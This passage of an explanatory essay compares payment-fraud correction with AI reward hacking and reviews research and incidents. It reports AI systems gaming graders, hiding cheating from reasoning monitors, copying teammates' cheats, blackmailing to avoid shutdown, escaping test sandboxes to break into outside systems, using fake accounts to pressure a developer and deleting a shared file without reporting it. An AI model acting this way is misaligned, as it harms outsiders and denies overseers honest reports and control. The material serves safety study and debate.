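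The ECB and the European Banking Authority (EBA) now use data from banks and other payment firms instead, so the newer figures don't continue the old series. The table combines both with figures from the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* and the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*.

| Cards covered | Fraud as a share of spending, start | Fraud as a share of spending, end |
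|---|---|---|
| European cards, old series | 0.048% (2008) | 0.028% (2021) |
| European cards, new series | 0.026% (first half of 2022) | 0.031% (second half of 2024) |
| British cards | 0.084% (2016) | 0.057% (2025) |
| US debit and prepaid cards from large banks | 0.078% (2011) | 0.176% (2023) |

The fraud rate fell in Britain and, until 2021, in the rest of Europe. British losses fell from £618 million in 2016 to £595 million in 2025, while card spending grew by about 42 percent, judging by the fraud rates. In the new European series, the rate rose to 0.033 percent in late 2022 and has since stayed between 0.031 and 0.034 percent.

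The US rate more than doubled by 2021, then leveled off. US spending on debit and prepaid cards more than tripled between 2009 and 2023, so the money lost grew much faster than the rate. Fraud losses were still less than 18 cents per $100 spent on the cards in the table.

Fraud across all the types of payment that the EBA and ECB track, including cards, rose 17 percent in 2024 to €4.2 billion, or about 0.002 percent of the total value of those payments. In Ireland, losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

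Official fraud figures can differ because they measure different things. The EBA (2025) announced that losses from card fraud had risen 29 percent in 2024, but the report it was announcing put the rise in the value of fraudulent card payments at 4 percent. The first figure is based on the losses that banks, customers and others bore, and the second on the total value of the payments themselves.

### Chip cards and the move online

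A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a thief who copies the stripe has a working card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copy useless at a terminal that requires the chip. In October 2015 the main US card networks began making shops bear the loss from a counterfeit card if the original card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. Banks and shops then moved to chips quickly.

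The Federal Reserve reports that fraud shifted from shops to remote payments, such as online purchases, after the change. A chip can't protect a purchase when the buyer only types in the card number. By 2023, remote payments accounted for 54 percent of fraud losses on the American cards in the table, or about 0.096 percent of spending. That was higher than the rate for all fraud in 2011.

Some of that growth would have happened without chips, because remote payments rose from about 10 percent of debit card payments in 2009 to 34 percent in 2023. Chips also did not end counterfeiting in the United States, where counterfeit cards still caused 17.5 percent of fraud losses in 2023. Those counterfeit losses were about 0.031 percent of spending, nearly as high as the rate for all card fraud in Europe. Many American cards still have a magnetic stripe, which probably explains part of the difference.

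British data show the effect of chips more clearly. British cards already had chips in 2016, so thieves typically used counterfeit copies in countries that had not yet switched to chips. As chip terminals spread around the world, counterfeit losses on British cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, a drop of 87 percent. The United States was one of the countries that switched, but the figures don't separate its contribution from that of other countries.

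Measured in money, displacement did not cancel this gain in Britain, since losses from remote purchases were about the same in 2025 as in 2016. But the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, while the average loss fell from about £300 to £132. A card thief, like a spammer whose messages earn less, can make up for smaller thefts by attempting more.

### Strong authentication and the move to scams

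European regulators next targeted remote fraud by requiring strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs that the customer is making the payment, such as a password and a code from the customer's phone. Payment firms across the market had introduced it by the end of 2020. In 2021, remote card fraud fell 12 percent to €1.28 billion, although total card spending rose 12 percent.

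The rule doesn't bind firms outside Europe, so payments to shops there provide a rough comparison group. The ECB reports how much fraud and spending grew in each region, which is enough to calculate the change in the fraud rate.

| Cross-border card payments in 2021 | Change in spending | Change in fraud | Change in fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To shops in the European payments area | +25.5% | −16% | −33% |
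| To shops elsewhere | +21.6% | +6% | −13% |

The rate also fell where the rule didn't apply, so authentication can't explain all of the improvement. If the rates in the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, authentication explains more than half of the fall within Europe. That is a strong assumption for 2021, when the pandemic was still disrupting travel and shopping.

Fraudsters adapted by getting customers to approve payments themselves. They trick some people into revealing a one-time code and persuade others to send a bank transfer to a fake investment fund or romantic partner. The bank then sees the real customer using their usual phone and providing every proof it asks for.

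Manipulation of the payer accounted for 74 percent of bank transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65 percent in 2023, according to the EBA and ECB. Total transfer fraud grew by 24 percent to €2.5 billion. These figures imply that fraud involving manipulation rose by about €0.5 billion, while other transfer fraud fell slightly. The increase in manipulation therefore made up most of the €602 million rise in all European payment fraud that year.

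The timing fits displacement but doesn't prove it, because social media and cheap online advertising would have helped scammers even if card fraud had stayed easy. UK Finance, which represents British banks, found that 66 percent of such scams began online. The group has an interest in publicizing this, since it wants technology companies to share the cost.

Britain's figures also show a shift from one kind of scam to another. British banks can check whether the name a customer enters matches the account that will receive the money. This helps when a criminal poses as the customer's lawyer and supplies false account details, but not when the customer means to pay an investment company that is itself fraudulent. Scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else fell from over half of losses in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. Losses to fraudulent sellers, investment schemes and romantic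 partners rose 35 percent in 2025, to £437 million.

### Wrongly declined payments and the fraud a bank accepts

A bank could stop nearly all fraud by declining nearly every payment. But when it wrongly declines a payment (a false positive), the shop may lose a sale, and the customer may be stranded at a petrol station or start using another bank's card. Loss statistics don't include these harms.

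Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Each fraud it misses causes a loss of €100, and each genuine payment it declines costs it €5 in lost fees, phone calls and customers who leave. The last two columns compare a bank that bears every fraud loss with one that bears only 28 percent.

| Setting | Frauds missed | Genuine payments declined | Cost if the bank bears all fraud losses | Cost if it bears 28% |
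|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1,000 | 0 | €100,000 | €28,000 |
| Loose | 400 | 1,000 | €45,000 | €16,200 |
| Medium | 200 | 4,000 | €40,000 | €25,600 |
| Strict | 100 | 10,000 | €60,000 | €52,800 |

A bank that bears all the losses does best with the medium setting. Moving from medium to strict would prevent another €10,000 of fraud but cost €30,000 in wrongly declined payments. In general, a bank should tighten its checks until the next euro spent on prevention, including the cost of wrongful declines, prevents only one euro of fraud, and accept the fraud that remains. Even at the medium setting, five out of six declined payments are genuine, for the same reason that an accurate spam detector still demotes many innocent sites.

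Large American card issuers bore 28 percent of fraud losses in 2023, down from 60 percent in 2011. The bank that bears 28 percent of the losses chooses the loose setting, which lets through twice as much fraud. Multiplying each group's share of the losses by the overall fraud rate shows who paid for the increase in fraud.

| Who bore the loss | Loss as a share of spending, 2011 | Loss as a share of spending, 2023 |
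|---|---|---|
| Card issuers | 0.047% | 0.050% |
| Shops | 0.030% | 0.088% |
| Cardholders | 0.001% | 0.038% |

Issuers' own losses hardly changed relative to spending, while those of shops and cardholders together roughly quadrupled. Judging by their own losses, issuers could have regarded fraud as under control throughout. They had less reason to prevent losses that fell on others, though this can't explain the whole increase, because shops run their own fraud checks.

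American rules treat some fraud as an ordinary business cost. The fee cap in the Federal Register (2023) let large issuers collect up to 21 cents per debit payment plus 0.05 percent of its value, and another cent if they met fraud-prevention standards. The Federal Reserve included the 0.05 percent to reflect issuers' fraud losses, and it almost exactly matches their loss rate in 2023.

European rules make a similar compromise between security and convenience. A payment firm with a low fraud rate may skip strong authentication for remote payments of up to €500 that it scores as low risk, but it is then liable for any unauthorized ones. In 2024, the fraud rate on card payments exempted in this way was between 0.08 and 0.09 percent, close to the 0.091 percent for all remote card payments. Evidently, either the firms' risk scores had not picked out unusually safe payments or fraudsters had learned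 to make theirs look safe.

### What the loss rates leave out

The European and British records are good evidence that constant correction can hold card fraud at a tolerable rate for a decade or more. But the card fraud rate does not include the harm from other kinds of payment fraud. Total British losses from card fraud, other unauthorized payments and scams rose 6 percent between 2020 and 2025, while the card fraud rate fell by a quarter. Consumer prices rose much faster than 6 percent, so total losses fell after inflation, even with the move to scams. The same comparison is impossible for earlier years because Britain has no comparable figures for scams before 2020.

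Some groups can also fare much worse than the overall rate suggests. Fraud losses on American prepaid cards were 3.1 percent of spending in 2023, nearly 18 times the average for all cards in the Federal Reserve's survey. Cardholders bore more than half of the loss.

The move from card fraud to scams also changes who pays. European customers bore 38 percent of losses from card fraud in 2024 but about 85 percent of losses from fraudulent bank transfers. Britain has required banks to refund many scam victims since October 2024, which gives them a stronger reason to stop scams. Scam losses still rose 19 percent in 2025, the first full year of the rule.

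That rise is hard to interpret because UK Finance records a scam when a bank confirms it, which can be years after the payment. Some of the scams counted in 2025 began before the refund rule, and some victims of that year's investment scams have yet to discover them. Until they do, the banks' models will be trained to treat those payments as genuine.

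## Experiments and incident reports on AI systems that game their scores

An AI system in training can learn to exploit the measure of its success even if nobody wants it to, unlike payment fraud, which starts with people who want to steal. This can happen because training makes behavior that earned a high score more likely.

### How training finds exploits

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more common. The grader may be a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or an automatic test, such as a program that checks the outputs of code the model writes.

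Suppose a coding model makes an honest attempt 99 percent of the time and passes the test in a fifth of those attempts. In the other 1 percent, it writes code that prints the outputs the test expects, which always passes. If each round of training changes the frequency of the two approaches in proportion to their pass rates, cheating rises to 5 percent of attempts after one round, 20 percent after two and 56 percent after three. Training can only reward exploits that the model tries, but a long run includes so many attempts that rare exploits turn up.

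A model can also learn to work out what its grader checks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved partway through training. In one, the model's workspace contained a hidden file with the grader's code, and the model added unrelated text processing to its program because the grader looked for it. The researchers picked striking examples, so these don't show how common such behavior was.

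### True quality rises, peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of what happens as optimization continues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Next, they optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one. The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

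The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favorite. The researchers measured the amount of optimization as the distance between the original spread of answers and the selected ones:

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the distance is measured in nats. For the best of 64 answers, it is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Each further nat requires almost three times as many answers.

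The gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of this distance. Here α reflects how much optimization helps at the start, and β reflects how quickly exploiting the reward model's errors reduces the gain. The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and sets the score of an unselected answer at zero.

| Answers to choose from | Distance (nats) | True score |
|---|---|---|
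| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With these values, the best of 60,000 answers is hardly better than the best of four. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

With reinforcement learning, true quality rose and fell in a similar way, but the formula was slightly different. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach a distance of about 10 nats before true quality declined. Reinforcement learning covers more distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so this doesn't make it safer than best-of-n at the same distance.

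Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Developers often try to limit the damage by penalizing a model for moving away from the original. This penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier.

If the reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the regressional form of Goodhart's law shrinks the gains from selection but doesn't reverse them, so it can't explain the fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that either the errors had an unusual pattern or another form of the law was involved.

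The experiment measured the whole curve, which would have been impractical with human judges. But the gold model only stood in for people, so the results show how far one model's scores can diverge from another's. The small reward models also stayed fixed during optimization.

### More data and a changing reward

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much extra comparisons help. They found that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

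√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the distance allowed. The formula fit the measured gains closely, explaining 97 to 99 percent of their variation.

More data therefore helps, but slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by about 41 percent and justifies about 7 more nats of optimization. Optimizing further than the data supports risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

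In both experiments, the researchers collected all the comparisons before they started optimizing. Neither experiment tested the closest equivalent of a ranking update, which is to have people compare the model's latest answers and then retrain the reward model on their choices. Such an update should help if those people can see what is wrong with the new answers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that repeated revision helps under strict conditions, but their proof is about a simplified mathematical model and doesn't establish whether revision helps in real training.

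Experiments have tested a related repair, in which developers add a new check to the reward. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues with a monitor that could detect cheating on coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating but stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning. In a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, models learned to conceal cheating even when training penalized only their final actions, and the concealed cheating carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

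These results show that changing the reward can make the next exploit harder to detect, but not that it always will. Baker and colleagues found the problem under strong optimization, and fresh human judgments might work better than an automatic monitor.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI testing organization Apollo Research changed what a model believed about its grader.

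The researchers took an early and a late version of the model from o3's reinforcement learning and trained two copies of each, using a different set of invented documents for each copy. According to one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

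| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favored finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favored honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Because the two copies differed only in the documents, this is good evidence that beliefs about the grader caused the difference in behavior. The tendency to side with the grader also rose in a wider set of 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied.

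These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. The figures also come from a single training run. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat. The grader's supposed preferences shifted the ordinary model's behavior by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

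Højmark and colleagues predict that the problem will grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. They also predict that a model that follows its grader may behave badly where there is no grader, and that new training examples may not fix this, because the model can score well on those too. The experiment on o3 directly supports only the first prediction.

### How often current models cheat

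The AI security company Gray Swan launched the widest public comparison of cheating rates, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It gives agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) ordinary work in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

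| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tracker is good evidence that models differ greatly, since all of them faced the same scenarios. It is weaker evidence for small differences, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Its 25 scenarios also can't show how often a model cheats in everyday use, where most tasks may offer no tempting shortcut. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It says it pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to developers.

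Newer models sometimes did much better than older ones from the same company, as Claude Opus 5.5 did compared with Opus 5. This could mean that developers are correcting the problem. But recent models also recognize more often that they are being tested, which makes those tests a less reliable guide for correcting it.

Researchers have several ways to count cheating, and each can miss some of it. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a language model read records of agents' reasoning and actions during cybersecurity tests. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the model may overlook some cases. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each successful case of cheating it reported in older test records, which removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in coding tasks so that software can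 detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted exploits, but an agent could still find others.

The problem can also grow while the rate of cheating stays steady. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could find exploits that are more harmful and harder to detect. The institute measured the attempts to cheat, but its warning is a forecast.

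### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have AI agents work in teams and build on one another's results. Vaid tested whether cheating spreads in such teams in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

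Seven percent of agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents working without it.

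When agents saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent of them cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, since they copied an accepted cheat more often than an identical rejected one. But many copied the rejected one too, perhaps simply because it was the only code they had seen pass the faulty test.

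Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in a smaller experiment, where 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent still cheated after a warning.

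The cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. The cheating mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

The experiments establish cause and effect because Vaid changed one thing at a time, such as the label on a cheat. The cheating spread without any further training of the models, so repairing a reward model would not by itself prevent it. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although another 2026 study found that an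 earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Incidents outside controlled tests

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. The Hugging Face case shows that attempts to game a score can harm outsiders, but a single incident isn't enough to estimate how likely another is.

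Collections of reports cover more cases, but with less certainty. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model classified 217 as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the complaints, and the number of tasks that went well is unknown, so we can't use them to calculate how often agents cheat. They also leave out any cheating that users didn't notice.

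The testing organization METR selected its cases more carefully. In its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 cases combined deception with actions beyond what the user had allowed, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had used it. This is encouraging, but a collection of documented incidents cannot include any whose evidence was lost.

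### Do corrections carry over to new situations?

Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training that rewarded open cheating also increased other misbehavior in unfamiliar situations. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that it can use the exploit without learning to disobey. This reduced the wider misbehavior but did not reliably prevent bad habits from carrying over to other situations.

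The reverse question is whether good behavior spreads too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a test of fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Blackmail isn't reward hacking, but the study shows how far a correction's effects can extend. According to Anthropic's summary on the link blog skybrian-links, the worst model blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of runs, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

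The kind of training mattered a great deal. Examples that closely resembled the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though the examples looked quite different from it. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* gives some of the figures:

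- Training on good responses cut blackmail from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, it fell to 3 percent.
- A set of advice examples achieved as much as a set of test-like examples 28 times its size.

The separate audits make this stronger evidence than a better score on the original test alone. But Anthropic ran the audits on its own models, and a perfect score on a well-known test doesn't show what those models would do in a situation nobody has thought to test.

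Corrections may also carry over less well when a model is more aware of its graders during training, as happened with alignment training in a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues that Højmark and colleagues describe.

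## The argument from search and spam to AI, tested point by point

AI developers have reduced some kinds of cheating and blackmail in their models, much as Google pushed content farms down its rankings. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether such corrections will keep working once AI systems are more capable than the people who check them.

### Why some expect correction to keep working

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make the closest published version of the reassuring argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or phishing. So they would rely mainly on defenses outside the model, such as email filters and browser protections, which have become effective against human attackers over decades.

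They expect the same defenses to help against a misaligned system, one that acts against the intent of its developer or user. The history of email supports this step less well, because engineers built filters to stop outsiders, not a program that already has an organization's passwords.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to catch bad behavior early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. Organizations would let a system make important decisions only after it had proved reliable in less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and note that defenders can examine a system's internal workings.

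*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI does good or harm when people put it to use, which leaves many chances to intervene. It favors placing many of the limits on AI's power outside the system, so that the system can't remove them by improving its own design. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, as only one part of a "broad portfolio of defenses". This position could therefore hold even if a reward model failed in some ways.

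Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put more trust in training itself. In a 2023 essay, they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, according to Byrnes's *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). They argue that developers control what a model sees in training and can read and change every number inside it. They also argue that training should tend to break up a secret plan, because the parts of the network that support the plan could raise the score more by doing something else.

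Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an AI system's goals may only need to be close enough to human ones, and that people may adapt, for example by learning to resist better advertising. She doesn't argue that people will correct bad objectives as they use AI systems. She also compares AI systems with corporations, which people have kept under control even though their goals don't fully match the public's. She concedes that a system that pretended to share its developers' goals could have almost any goal, and she still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern.

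### Why others expect it to stop working

In Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), correction works at first. People notice when a proxy goes wrong, improve it and restrict the worst abuses. As AI makes the world more complex, correcting proxies becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people hand the job to systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue something easy to measure. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe might hide its failures and suppress complaints. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

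Christiano also describes a faster failure. Training might produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and these would do well in tests because good results would bring them more influence. People could suppress such systems only while they had some advantage over them in understanding. Eventually many systems might fail together, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, and people might be unable to recover.

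Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that people will get only one attempt at making a system safe once it is capable enough to kill everyone, because a serious mistake would leave nobody to correct it. He thinks that with unlimited retries, researchers would work out within a century which ideas succeed. He could therefore accept what the history of search shows about repair and still reject the argument from search to AI, because search engineers always had another try. He also expects some faults to appear only in highly capable systems, or to return in them after an early patch seemed to work.

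### Which premises the differences affect

The second premise of the reassuring argument, that correction has kept pace in search and email, is about history, so differences between spam and AI cannot make it false. They can weaken the first premise, that a proxy fails only if optimization outruns correction, or the third, that AI developers can correct their proxies in the same way. The table shows whether each difference supports or weakens the argument.

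| Difference from search | Current AI systems | Systems more capable than their overseers | Premise affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who optimizes | Favorable: the developer can inspect, retrain and roll back the model | Uncertain: the system might work against its developer | Third |
| Visibility of failures | Mixed: detailed records, but rare failures escape tests | Unfavorable if the system behaves well only when watched | Third |
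| Reversibility | Mixed: depends on what people let an agent do | Unfavorable: one failure could be final | First |
| Speed | Mixed: fast rollback, but fast failures too | Unfavorable if people can't follow events | Third |
| Price of an attack | Unfavorable in training, better against human misuse | Depends on limits outside the system | Third |
| What correction selects for | Uncertain | Unfavorable if some faults stay hidden | First |
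| The judge's understanding | Good for checkable work, poorer for open-ended work | Unfavorable unless tools close the gap | Third |
| Independent attackers or copies | Mixed: one repair can cover every copy | Unfavorable: copies might fail together | Third |

### What a developer can see and undo

The best reason to think that AI developers could do better than search engineers is that they can rerun the same situation thousands of times, examine the model's internal activity and return to an earlier version. Google can't read a spammer's plans, and a spammer who loses one site can start another.

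However, *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* points to a huge gap between having a model's numbers and knowing what they do. Byrnes also doubts that training would reliably remove a secret plan, since a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain's own learning erasing it. And a developer can't roll back a model that other people have downloaded. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, says publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

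The comparison with spam also depends on whether the AI system has aims of its own. Spammers do, which makes spam a case of the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. A model that has stumbled on a flaw in its grader may have no aim beyond the task. But a system that sought influence, as Christiano fears, would be an adversary inside the developer's training process, with far more chances to learn about the checks than any spammer has.

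Developers also keep better records than search companies can. After finding three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic discovered that its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

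The fourth break-in happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A full record had existed all along, but nobody had looked in the right place. The wider search also relied on a Claude model to detect misconduct by other Claude models, so it could have missed behavior that all of them would classify as acceptable.

A developer can also notice a fault without repairing it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic partly blamed the incidents on motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it had described in earlier safety reports.

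Rare failures are harder to find in advance. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of five, 20 test runs have a 99 percent chance of revealing the problem. If it misbehaves in one run out of a million, 10,000 test runs have only a 1 percent chance, yet 10 million uses a day would produce about ten failures daily. Developers would then depend on outside reports to learn about these failures. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that Europe's reporting duty has important limits and that some incidents could go unreported.

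Some harms are hard to trace to a cause even when everyone can see them. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast car crashes, which people can usually trace to a faulty product, with the harms of social media, which researchers still dispute. They expect some uses of AI to resemble each. An agent that deletes a database is like a car crash, while a chatbot that makes its users slightly worse at judging evidence is more like social media or a slow decline in search results.

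### A week of spam and an hour of access

Suppose a spam page misleads 1,000 people a day and ranks for a week before Google removes it. It misleads 7,000 people, but would have misled 3,500 if Google had removed it in half the time. Each day saved prevents some harm, and the people who were misled can usually try another page.

Suppose an agent, in its first hour of work, destroys the only copy of a company's customer records. The records are lost whether the developer finds out that afternoon or a week later, so a quick response can protect only other companies.

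If 10,000 such agents start work every hour, and one in 20,000 does something irreversible in its first hour, there will be about 12 such acts in a day. If the developer withdraws the model after six hours, there will be about three. Fast correction prevents most of the harm, but only a safeguard in place before the action, such as a backup or an approval step, can prevent the first case.

Society can survive three companies losing their records, but if a single failure could be catastrophic, as in Yudkowsky's argument, responding quickly afterwards doesn't help. This weakens the first premise, which assumes that correction can come after a failure as long as it keeps pace overall.

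Narayanan and Kapoor suggest several precautions that don't depend on a fast repair. Engineers can make actions reversible, give a system only the access it needs, and stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want people to approve every action, because the reviewers would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would take less work, but somebody has to identify those actions beforehand.

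That can be difficult even in a test. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, and the institute had deliberately given it internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model at one point used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Even if testers stop a run like this, they can't undo what a stranger has already read or installed.

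Speed can also help either side. Google took about three years to answer content farms with Panda, while an AI developer can go back to an earlier model as soon as it notices a problem. Organizations also adopt new technology slowly, which gives regulators and engineers time. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for that adoption. When the first internet worms spread, they briefly upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and teenagers brought down major websites.

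*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two researchers, argues that gradual effects do not imply that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This matters for correction because slow adoption limits how many places a failure can reach, but not how fast it happens once a system is in use. For example, a bank might take ten years to approve an agent that could then empty an account in seconds.

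### What could take the place of a spammer's costs

Email defenders could make spam unprofitable because spammers had to pay for delivery and collect money from customers. A model in training has no income to lose, and its developer pays for every attempt, including the ones that discover exploits.

Developers can imitate a price by penalizing cheating. Suppose an undetected cheat scores one point more than honest work, a detected cheat scores L points less, and a check detects a share p of cheats. Cheating then raises the average score if

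(1 − p) > pL, or p < 1/(1 + L)

With a penalty of 9 points, cheating is worthwhile only if the check catches fewer than one cheat in ten. Even an unreliable check can therefore discourage cheating, although honest work that it wrongly flags gets the same penalty. But if the check never catches a certain kind of cheat, no penalty is large enough to discourage it.

The bank accounts that spammers needed didn't have this weakness, because sellers had to collect payment even when their messages fooled the filters. The nearest equivalents for an AI agent are things it needs whatever its aims, such as passwords, money, computing power and a network connection. Narayanan and Kapoor favor outside limits on such things, but these limits can fail through ordinary human error. In the four incidents Anthropic examined, the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected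 them.

The lessons of email apply better when a person uses AI to attack others. A phisher still has to pay for the model and collect the stolen money, so defenders can try to make the attack unprofitable.

### When correction hides the fault

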